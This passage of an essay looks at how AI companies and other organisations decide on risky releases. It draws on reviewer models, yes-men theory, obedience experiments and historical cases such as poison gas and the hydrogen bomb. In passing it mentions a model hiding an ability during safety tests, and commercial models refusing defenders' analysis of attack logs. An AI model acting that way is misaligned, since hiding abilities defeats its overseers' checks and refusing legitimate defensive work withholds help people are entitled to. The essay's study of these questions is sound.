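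Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

They propose several remedies. The members of the group can share what they know or let a majority vote decide. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate before acting, because acting alone probably means being the most optimistic. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. American microbiologists used a collective remedy in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks together at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

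Critics doubt that people should generally defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that deference might not have made history go better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it, but reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects more narrowly that people wrongly apply the curse to every kind of agent, including rational ones.

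The curse requires that one actor's decision is enough to cause a release and that the actors' errors are independent. The first condition holds when a company publishes a model's weights, but it fits hosted access less well because the company can withdraw access later. The second condition probably does not hold for AI companies, since they use similar tests and can read each other's published results. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also mean that the companies may all miss the same danger. The theory also leaves out profit, which companies pursue alongside the common good and which can push several of them towards release at once.

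### Whom withholding delays

If other companies will soon offer a similar capability, withholding at best gains time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who benefits from that time. Well-resourced attackers, such as a state agency or a criminal group, may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities through its API or find a foreign equivalent, while the people who maintain widely used software often cannot. So withholding may delay defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

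Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at random, at a constant average rate. With the paper's illustrative figures, attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Release gives the capability to everyone who still lacks it. At these rates, that would be 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders after a year. Immediate release would therefore help defenders more if the capability is equally useful to both. If attackers can do much more with it, release may help them more, even though a smaller share of them lacked it.

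This does not settle whether to release. Open weights also help opportunists, people with little skill or money who would not have found a substitute, and nobody can take the weights back. Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access through the developer's servers
- early access for selected defenders, followed by open weights
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

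Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions, and in 32.3% when he widened them.

His result on early access is more useful because it does not require putting a value on every benefit and harm. Defenders gain a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. At the paper's illustrative rates, they succeed 18% of the time with a month of early access and 70% with a year. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, they may succeed only 11% of the time with a year, and even unlimited early access would not raise that figure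 much. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited group of customers, the benefit depended on how quickly they could repair flaws, which the length of their early access alone does not show.

The case against withholding depends on attackers finding substitutes faster than defenders do, and nobody has measured either rate. Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models performing comparably to closed models released four to seven months earlier. But that is only the lag between releases of comparable models, and a small hospital may take far longer to put a downloadable model to use.

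The Hugging Face attack is one example of defenders losing access. When the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. This shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but not how often they do.

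Commey also assumes that the developer can commit to a policy and a timetable. That is doubtful in an AI company, where a chief executive can cut short the early-access period when a rival launches. The executive's interests may also differ from the public's. Controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it slows attackers, and open weights can undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. A company may sincerely give safety as its reason for either choice, but if the choice is also profitable, it is weak evidence of the company's motive.

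### What a second reviewer adds

Inside a company, the risk depends partly on how many people must agree to a release. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if each successive reviewer approves it, with a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve it. A hierarchy stops more bad projects than a polyarchy does, but also more good ones.

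Suppose one reviewer passes a dangerous release with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. Adding a second reviewer of equal skill has these effects:

| Arrangement | Dangerous releases that pass | Safe releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 81% |
| Both must approve, but the second copies the first half the time | 12% | 85.5% |
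| Both must approve, but the second always copies | 20% | 90% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can approve | 36% | 99% |

A second independent check cuts the chance of passing a dangerous release to a fifth of what it was, but it also raises the share of safe releases that fail from one in ten to nearly one in five. With the earlier stakes, a gain of 100 and a loss of 600, the second check is barely worth adding, since it raises the average value only from 69 to 70.5. If the loss were 6,000, it would turn an average loss of 39 into an average gain of about 49. Failing a safe release probably does less harm in practice than the model assumes, because a company can correct a rejected release and submit it again.

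Bostrom and colleagues also note that vetoes create the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five people can each block a project whose true value is +1, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. Giving everyone a veto is therefore a poor way to make a company careful, and its staff would soon look for ways around the vetoes.

The benefit of a second check depends on how independently the second reviewer judges. If that reviewer copies the first half the time, the company may believe it has a 4% risk when the true figure is 12%, and it can't tell from the signatures whether any copying took place. The reviewer may copy out of sensible deference to a colleague who has spent longer on the tests, rather than out of laziness or cowardice.

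AI companies are unlikely to have fully independent reviewers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive rely on reports by the same staff, so a model that concealed an ability during the tests could mislead both. Group members whom the chief executive appoints may also give weight to what he wants. An outside assessor who runs different tests would be more independent, even if no more skilled. An easier improvement is to have the second reviewer write down a view before reading the first reviewer's.

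Overruling reviewers can undo these gains. Suppose there are two independent reviewers and the chief executive overrules one rejection in ten, regardless of the reason for it. The chance that a dangerous release goes out rises from 4% to 13.6%, which is higher than if the second reviewer had copied the first reviewer half the time. The result is better if she overrules mainly mistaken rejections, but she would need a way to recognise them that the reviewers lack.

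### Advice that drifts towards the boss

Advisers may copy their superior rather than each other. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that an ordinary attempt to make employees work hard can cause this, even if nobody is vain or afraid.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model plainly. A boss has only a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best value for a design, and employs someone to investigate it. Nobody will ever learn the true answer, so she can tell whether the employee worked hard only by comparing his estimate with hers. She therefore pays him more the closer the two are.

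An employee who knows nothing of his boss's opinion does best by reporting honestly, since his best guess at the truth is also his best guess at her estimate. Once he learns something of what she thinks, the two guesses differ, and his pay depends on how well he guesses her estimate. If his tests suggest a 10% risk of serious harm and he has heard her mention 2%, reporting 6% will earn him more than reporting 10%. The boss then takes the small gap between their figures as confirmation of her own.

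Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up performance pay to get honest advice. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, competition between employees is also enough to make them agree too much with preconceived ideas.

A boss in this model should hide her opinion until the advice is in. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their views clear. The post suggests that they do this to display dominance, or because their own superiors will judge them by how well their staff agree with them. An AI company's chief executive who announces a launch date before the tests are finished has revealed what she thinks the tests should find.

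Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that honesty and effort need not conflict, and prove that a well-designed contract can secure both. The drift is therefore avoidable in principle, but a safety team works under salaries, shares and hopes of promotion rather than an optimal contract.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. This argument is strongest where bad advice quickly hurts the firm itself, and much weaker for dangerous releases, because the harm may come late and fall on outsiders.

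Prendergast's result depends on the lack of an objective check on the adviser, and AI safety advice often lacks such a check. If a tester reports a 10% chance of disaster, nothing will go wrong nine times in ten even if he is exactly right, and a superior can easily conclude that he was alarmist. The result applies less to narrow questions, such as whether a model can complete a particular attack, because someone else can repeat the test. Fixed pass marks help for the same reason. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that firms use bureaucratic procedures to limit favouritism even though these sometimes give worse results than judgement would.

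Advice can also be distorted for reasons other than pay. In *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), an adviser recommends one of several projects to a superior, who can reject them all. He shares her preferences among the projects but places no value on what she would do instead. He may recommend a project that looks better to her, even if another would be better for both of them.

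A safety team might face this problem if it proposed a staged release to a chief executive who would launch at once if she rejected the plan. The team might recommend two weeks of testing because she would accept that, although six weeks would be better for both of them. Her records would then show that she had followed the team's advice.

### Staff who may drag their feet

Agreement among staff is not always good for a leader. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) consider a boss who chooses a project and a subordinate who carries it out. The boss has better information but also has a favourite project. The subordinate may prefer a different one, and may not work hard on a project he dislikes. Success requires both the right project and his effort, so the boss has to consider how hard he will work before she decides.

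A made-up example shows how a subordinate's effort can discipline his boss. Suppose she can launch now or stage the release, and her information, which is right 70% of the time, favours staging. A successful immediate launch is worth 3 to her personally and a successful staged release is worth 1. If the subordinate works equally hard on either, launching is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to her and staging 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she ignores her information and launches. Now suppose he puts in the necessary effort with probability 0.4 for a launch and 0.6 for a staged release. Launching is then worth 0.36 and staging 0.42, so she follows her information, even though he hasn't argued with her or refused an order.

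Dissent also makes the boss more credible. If everyone knows that she cannot just follow her own preferences, the subordinate has more reason to believe that her orders reflect real information, and he may work harder as a result. But dissent also means that he more often has to carry out projects he does not care for, so the best amount of it is limited. That amount is larger when the boss has more information that her staff lack.

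Evidence from real companies is suggestive at most. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in the working-paper version of *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, describe companion research in which companies did better when more of their top executives were already in post when the chief executive arrived. They caution that this does not test the theory, because such executives may instead help by being more willing to alert the board to misconduct.

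The model depends on the boss needing her subordinates' effort. An AI company needs its staff to build AI models, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Releasing a finished AI model takes much less work, so a few willing engineers may be enough. The staff must also want something different from what the boss wants. If she has hired people who share her enthusiasm, or if their stock will be worth more after a launch, her need for their effort pushes her towards release.

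The assumption that the boss knows more than her staff fits AI companies least well. She may know more about competitors and customers, but the testers usually know more about the danger. Landier and colleagues do not recommend dissent in every organisation, and they suggest that when politicians know no more than government officials, for instance about whether a terrorist attack is likely, appointing officials who share the politicians' views is better for motivation. Their model therefore supports independent-minded engineers, who carry out the leader's decision, more clearly than independent-minded testers. The argument for independent testers is instead that a second reviewer who always agrees adds nothing.

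## Experiments and surveys on obeying or challenging a superior

In obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram found that many volunteers obeyed when a man they had just met told them to keep hurting a stranger. Unlike the advisers in Prendergast's model of yes-men, who earn more by agreeing with their boss, the volunteers had no financial reason to obey. Milgram paid them $4.50 on arrival and told them that nothing they did would affect the payment.

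### Orders to give electric shocks

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) describes the basic procedure. Each volunteer arrived with a second man who secretly worked for the experimenter. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and the other man the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into an electric chair in the next room. The teacher had to test the learner's memory and punish each mistake with a stronger shock, moving up one step at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the learner protested more and more insistently while the experimenter told the teacher to carry on. Of 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts.

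Milgram described his obedience experiment to 40 adults who had not taken part and asked where they would stop. All of them said they would defy the experimenter, and none expected to go past 300 volts.

He ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compiled the results, checking them against his handwritten records in the Yale archive. Several versions bear on how authority works in an organisation:

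| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 26 of 40 |
| Same procedure, with different actors as experimenter and learner | 20 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives the teacher his telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers side with the experimenter | 29 of 40 |
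| A fellow teacher gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Six fewer people obeyed when the actors changed, though the change should have made no difference. Gaps of that size may therefore be due to chance, but several of the other gaps are much larger.

Volunteers obeyed the experimenter much less when he gave his orders by telephone. In his 1974 book, Milgram reports that some volunteers assured the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage while they gave the weakest shock. A distant superior may be easier to disobey, but he may also not find out when people disobey him.

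Most volunteers also stopped when two people in charge openly disagreed. Under Anthropic's rules of 2024 and 2025, the responsible scaling officer shared release decisions with the chief executive, so a visible dispute between them might have affected the staff even if the chief executive had prevailed. This is a guess based on 20 volunteers in a laboratory, and it would not apply to a private dispute.

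Refusal by colleagues had one of the largest effects. Two fellow teachers, who both worked for Milgram, walked away from the machine, one after 150 volts and the other after 210. Of the 40 volunteers, 36 defied the experimenter, compared with 14 in the standard version. Afterwards, 27 of the 36 told Milgram they would have stopped anyway. Many of them must have been wrong, since so few people stopped when they were alone. A manager will therefore learn little by asking staff whether their colleagues influenced them.

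Those refusals did not persuade everyone to stop. Milgram quotes a volunteer who was tempted to follow the two colleagues who had quit but worried about how long the experiment would take if he left too. After they quit, he seems to have felt more obliged to help finish the work. The last tester willing to sign off on a product could feel the same way.

Encouragement from colleagues increased obedience only slightly beyond the effect of the experimenter's orders. Volunteers obeyed most when somebody else pressed the switch, and most jobs in a product launch are similar to that arrangement. An engineer who prepares the servers or writes the announcement contributes to any harm only through other people's actions.

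Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions of Milgram's shock experiment together and found that explicit instructions to increase the shocks had the strongest influence on obedience. Few volunteers gave the maximum shock when the experimenter let them choose the level. Overall, 43.6% of volunteers obeyed fully, although the experiment is known for showing that most people obey. This average depends on which versions Milgram ran, so it does not measure how obedient people are in general.

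### What the volunteers thought they were doing

Ethical rules have made it hard to repeat the experiment in full. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped after 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demanded to leave. In Milgram's data, about four in five of those who went beyond this level continued to the end. Burger found that 28 of 40 people were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version. Among participants who had seen another teacher refuse, 19 of 30 were still ready to continue, so a colleague's example had far less effect than in Milgram's experiment. Burger used one refusing colleague instead of Milgram's two, and she quit at 90 volts, before the learner had protested strongly.

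Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's assistant, questioned how far Burger's study was a replication. Burger's design protected his participants, whom he had also screened for psychological problems, but it left out the later stages, in which Milgram's volunteers had to keep overriding a man's desperate protests. The result shows that people today will begin to obey as Milgram's volunteers did, but we can only extrapolate that they would continue to the end.

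There are more serious doubts about Milgram's original study. The writer Gina Perry spent four years researching his archive and listened to 140 recordings of the sessions, according to Brannigan, a sociologist who later worked with her. Milgram had published a script of four prompts for the experimenter to use on reluctant teachers. Haslam and colleagues, one of whom is Perry, note that on the tapes the experimenter often went beyond this script. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance. This does not make the obedience unreal, but it means that the results came from conditions chosen to produce it, not typical ones.

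Some volunteers may also have seen through the deception. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by another of Milgram's assistants. In 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed the shocks hurt gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. The doubters may have obeyed because they thought nobody was suffering. But people reported their beliefs afterwards, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say he had never believed the shocks were real. Widespread disbelief would also make it hard to explain why two colleagues' refusal had such a large effect.

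Milgram thought that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people do harm because they identify with an authority who presents the harm as virtuous. On this account, known as engaged followership, Milgram's volunteers were helping with what they took to be worthwhile science, not simply doing as they were told.

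In Milgram's obedience experiment and its replication, the experimenter gave reluctant participants up to four prompts in a fixed order. In the second, he told them that the experiment required them to continue, and in the fourth, that they had no other choice. Burger, Girgis and Manning reported in 2011 that no participant in the replication continued after hearing the fourth prompt. The most direct order was the least effective, though only the most reluctant participants heard it.

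A 2025 paper, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, rejects engaged followership. It points out that in one of the versions of Milgram's experiment where obedience was highest, experts judged that a volunteer would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. It also cites research in which people obeyed just as often when the supposed memory study was only a marketing test. The second finding counts against the idea that devotion to science explains the results, although people can also feel loyal to a commercial project they have agreed to help.

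The dispute matters to a company that wants its safety staff to object. Protecting their jobs can help if they give way because they fear the boss. It will change little if they give way because they share the boss's belief in the product, and the company then needs some reviewers who don't care whether the product launches. Both motives can exist in the same office. People usually join an AI developer because they think the technology is important, so shared belief seems at least as likely as fear.

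### Nurses and a telephone order

Charles Hofling, an American psychiatrist, tested obedience in working hospitals in 1966. A caller using an unfamiliar doctor's name told a nurse on duty to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten" and promised to sign for it later. The drug was a harmless fake, but its label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. It was not on the hospital's approved list, and the rules barred nurses from acting on such an order. Of 22 nurses, 21 began to follow the order before a researcher stopped them. When Hofling's team described the situation to other nurses, 10 of 12 said they would refuse.

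Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, and only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. This time the drug was Valium, a common sedative, so the nurses knew from experience that the dose was too high. They were also free to talk to colleagues, whereas Hofling's nurses had to deal with the call alone.

The two changes occurred together, so the studies cannot show how much each contributed. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies. Still, knowledge and having other people present are both plausible reasons, and Milgram's results with colleagues who refused also suggest that the presence of others matters.

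A powerful new AI model is more like Astroten than Valium because nobody has years of experience with it in ordinary use. Its equivalent of the drug label is a test report, which a confident superior can call too cautious. A company can do more about testers' isolation than about the model's unfamiliarity. It can let testers discuss a result with colleagues before they answer the executive who wants a decision. Colleagues who talk first will give less independent opinions, but for a tester who is likely to give in alone, the support is probably worth the loss of independence.

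### Refusing, reporting and speaking up

A subordinate can refuse an order without telling anyone else, so *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) studied refusing and reporting separately. A researcher in Amsterdam told students about an experiment on sensory deprivation that had badly distressed earlier participants. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the ill effects, and then left the room. The student could write the message, decline, or report him to a research committee using forms the team had left nearby.

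The researchers compared what 149 students did with what 138 others, who only read about the situation, predicted they would do:

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Actually did it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 4% | 77% |
| Refused | 32% | 14% |
| Reported the researcher | 65% | 9% |

The task is closer to a product launch than Milgram's is, because participants are asked to write favourable publicity that leaves out a known danger. The students had no job to lose and could report anonymously, yet fewer than one in ten did. Employees risk more, but they also have weeks to think and colleagues to ask, so the rate in a company could be higher or lower. The predictions are the more useful finding. When staff say in a survey that they would report a dangerous release, or executives say that their people would speak up, that is not good evidence that they would.

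A study in medicine suggests that people can learn to challenge a superior. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put trainee anaesthetists through simulated operations in which senior colleagues made questionable decisions. After the first simulation, instructors taught them the "two-challenge rule", borrowed from aviation. A junior following the rule raises a concern twice and, if the answers are inadequate, takes it to someone else. The trainees also practised explaining their concerns and asking for the senior's reasoning. In the next simulation, they challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively.

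The trainees had just rehearsed the skill, and some of the gain may have come from knowing what kind of test to expect. Raemer and colleagues (2016) used a stronger design, randomly assigning qualified anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after the simulation. Those who attended it first spoke up no more than the others. Training may help juniors find the words, but a short course seems unlikely to outweigh the influence of a working relationship. Both studies also took place in a simulator, where no patient was at risk and an argument with a surgeon would have no lasting consequences.

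The second half of the two-challenge rule, taking the concern to someone else, depends on the organisation as much as on the junior. A trainee can call another consultant, but an ordinary tester at OpenAI would need a safe way to reach the board.

### Answering to an audience with known views

Milgram's experimenter gave orders, whereas many superiors only ask for an opinion. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone. People who knew that person's view tended to move towards it, because this is the easiest way to win approval and saves the effort of working out a position.

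An audience can have a better effect when people don't know its views. Because they can't simply agree with it, they consider more sides of the question and anticipate objections, which Lerner and Tetlock call pre-emptive self-criticism. This works only if people learn about the audience before they make up their minds. If they learn about it afterwards, they put the extra thought into defending what they have already said.

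Lerner and Tetlock list further conditions under which accountability makes people think more critically. The audience should be well informed, want an accurate answer, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about how people reached a judgement, not only how things turned out. Even then, more thought does not guarantee a better answer. In some experiments, people who had to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, presumably to show that they had considered everything.

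A chief executive can hardly hide her hopes from a safety adviser when the whole company is preparing for a launch. It may be easier to add a second reader whose preference the adviser does not know, such as an outside assessor, and to tell the adviser about that reader at the start. If the company brings in the assessor only after the safety team has made its recommendation, it may get the same advice with a better-written defence.

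An executive who has already told customers or investors when a model will be ready has publicly committed herself, and she may respond to new test results by looking for reasons to keep the date.

These findings come mostly from short laboratory tasks, many of them with students. An adviser in a company has two audiences, the boss and professional colleagues, and the colleagues may think less of someone who signs a weak report. The experiments usually had a single audience, so they are weaker evidence of whose opinion would influence the adviser more.

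### Silence at work

Surveys and interviews reach people with careers to protect, but rely on self-reports. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Some worried about damaging a relationship, and others thought speaking up would change nothing. Formal retaliation was only one of several concerns, so a law against it, such as California's, would address only part of the problem.

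Forty people is a small group, and one such memory in a whole career is not much to admit to. The large surveys mostly ask a different question, whether people feel pressure to break rules or standards. The *Global Business Ethics Survey 2023* (2023), from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American organisation for compliance professionals, found that a median of 28% across 42 countries did. In an article on the legal website JD Supra, Jaeger puts the number of respondents at more than 70,000 and gives earlier figures of 20% in 2019 and 29% in 2020. The pandemic or changes in the survey may partly explain the jump between those two years.

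ECI (2025) reported that US employees were less likely than in 2020 to feel pressure to compromise standards, see misconduct or experience what they regarded as retaliation. But those who did see misconduct were less likely to report it. A company that measures only pressure could therefore think its staff were becoming more willing to speak up when they were becoming less willing.

Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) drew on more than 1.2 million responses from 98 companies and found that half of the employees who witness misconduct do not report it. Ethisphere sells services to improve corporate ethics, and companies that take part in such a survey probably care more about the subject than most. The sample is therefore not representative, and the share who do not report could well be higher in ordinary firms.

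Seniority does not seem to protect people from pressure to keep quiet about misconduct. In EY's *Global Integrity Report 2024*, 65% of board members and 57% of senior managers said they felt pressure not to report it, compared with 50% of employees. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 5,464 people worldwide. Directors may simply hear of more misconduct, and the survey does not show who applied the pressure. Still, directors may not feel free to speak either, which matters if a company relies on its board to hear warnings that staff are afraid to give. The report also found that 38% of respondents said they would be willing to behave unethically if a manager asked them to. That looks like a minimum, because people asked to predict their own behavior in Milgram's and Bocchiaro's experiments underestimated how often they would obey.

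All three organisations ask about misconduct or broken standards, but a tester who thinks a release is two months too early has usually seen neither. The chief executive may be within her rights to go ahead. The concern is probably harder to raise because no rule has been broken and no hotline covers it.

### Games about an AI race

None of these studies follows a team of experts deciding over months whether to release something worth billions. Milgram's volunteers had about an hour, knew nothing about electric shocks and would never see the experimenter again. The engineers on the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch knew their hardware and had to keep working with the managers they were contradicting. Expertise and time could make people more likely to stand firm, and shared investment in a project could make them more compliant, but laboratory experiments cannot settle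 which effect is stronger.

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising comes closest to simulating the stakes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents what three people who run the game drew from 43 sessions held between 2020 and 2024. Players divide into teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and decide what AI research to pursue, openly or in secret. The race ends when one or more teams build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll, adjusted for the safety work done, then helps decide whether that AI is safe.

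No team delayed deploying such a system because of imminent safety concerns, although the person running the game explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. Many players already knew about the dangers. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Players in the role of companies often lectured governments on the importance of safety but neglected it themselves until late in the game. When teams agreed to slow down, at least one usually broke the agreement in secret.

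The game may have produced much of this striking consistency. The people who drew these lessons also designed the game, judged the players' moves and set the conditions for winning. They deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, which left players less time for caution. Their account relies partly on memory because they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. Players also came mostly from circles already interested in AI risk, and they had a few hours to reach an ending. They lost nothing real by gambling, and may even have wanted to see what would happen.

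Each team usually had two or three players, and none had a boss with power over their careers. They faced pressure from rivals and behaved much like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which cut precautions to stay ahead. The games therefore add little evidence about advisers who must contradict a superior.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that the games often went better when players paused development before anyone had built the most advanced systems. Teams that had a finished system and rivals close behind deployed it. If companies behave at all similarly, a safety review during training is more likely to stop a dangerous model than one held the week before launch.

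## Historical decisions on poison gas, the hydrogen bomb and two vaccines

Archives and official reviews show how people decided when their careers and many lives were at stake, which experiments and games do not. Four well-documented cases are Winston Churchill's proposal to use poison gas in 1944, the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the American vaccination programmes against swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19 in 2020. Advisers or regulators urged restraint in all but the swine flu case, in which health officials pressed their superiors to act.

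### Poison gas, 1944

Britain had promised in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use poison gas first, but it kept a stock in case Germany did. In October 1940 the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services, asked for plans for "instant retaliation" against a German gas attack. The Air Staff responded with *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940).

Some British leaders were willing to use gas first. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed near, General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using it on German troops as they landed. The Herald quotes two officers who objected. The Director of Home Defence wrote that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, and suffer serious retaliation, for "a minor tactical surprise". Major General Henderson, Dill's chief of staff, thought some officers would "begin to wonder whether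 it really mattered which side won". Churchill sided with Dill, but the invasion never came.

Churchill returned to the idea on 6 July 1944, a month after the Allied landings in Normandy. German flying bombs were hitting London, and he expected large rockets to follow. In a minute to General Ismay, his link with the Chiefs of Staff, he wrote that he would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or if it would shorten the war by a year. He thought it absurd to consider morality, and compared changing attitudes to gas with changing fashions in skirts.

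Churchill also made his own preference plain. *Churchill's 'N'* (2006), a blog post about the episode, reproduces the end of the minute, in which he demanded a study "in cold blood by sensible people", not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", and added that the idea "can only be discarded for a big reason". He told the planners to leave Stalin and Roosevelt to him. Decades later Reginald Jones, a wartime intelligence officer, recalled Churchill also considering gas at a War Cabinet committee in the same year as the minute, according to NZPA-AAP's *Churchill considered using poison gas*. If Jones remembered correctly, the minute was more than a passing outburst.

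In Prendergast's model of yes-men, staff who know their boss's view this clearly drift towards it, but the Joint Planning Staff, who carried out the study, did not. Their report of 26 July left morality out, as Churchill wanted, and concluded on military grounds that starting gas warfare would do the Allies more harm than good, because Germany could retaliate against London and the Allied armies in France. On 29 July Churchill replied that he was "not at all convinced", but that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time. He asked the Chiefs to keep the matter under review.

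Formally, the planners and the Chiefs could only advise. Churchill was both prime minister and minister of defence, and nobody below him had a veto. But even if he had overruled the Chiefs, he would still have needed the armed forces to carry out the attack and his allies to accept it. He also lost little by giving way, because the Allies were winning the war by bombing with ordinary explosives and keeping gas for retaliation, and they could go on doing so.

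Historians disagree about whether conscience, fear of retaliation or military usefulness mattered most. Churchill had ruled out moral arguments in advance, so the planners' report cannot show how much conscience mattered, though his remark about parsons suggests that he expected moral opposition. Fear of retaliation had not deterred him in 1940, when Britain was at least as exposed but defeat seemed close. By 1944 he needed to believe that gas would shorten the war, and the planners gave him no reason to. Military usefulness therefore seems to have decided the matter, with retaliation counted among the disadvantages of using gas. The planners probably did better by arguing on military grounds, since he had already prepared his reply to a moral objection.

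### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

American scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb five years later did rely partly on morality. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials expected. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to fuse deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and release far more energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

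The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but thought only a full test could show whether a design worked. The bomb would probably be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and adding cheap deuterium would make it more powerful still. The members concluded that nobody could use such a weapon only on military targets.

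They still wanted the commission to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs, to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons and, if tests went well, to develop "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more powerful. They argued that a large stock of atomic bombs would be a sufficient answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

The committee split over what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex arguing that the bomb "should never be produced". They thought an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that American restraint might set an example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their proposal still gave the US president more options than the majority's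 did. The United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb. They thought that, even without inspections, it could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

Oppenheimer had to explain the committee's position in 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he accepted that the majority annex opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. But he also testified that members had told the commission their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe during the meeting but had written beforehand that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should not go ahead. The other eight were therefore unanimous only that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment.

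In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that the question could not be "finally resolved within the Commission". David Lilienthal, their chairman, opposed the bomb, while Lewis Strauss, a fellow commissioner, campaigned for it.

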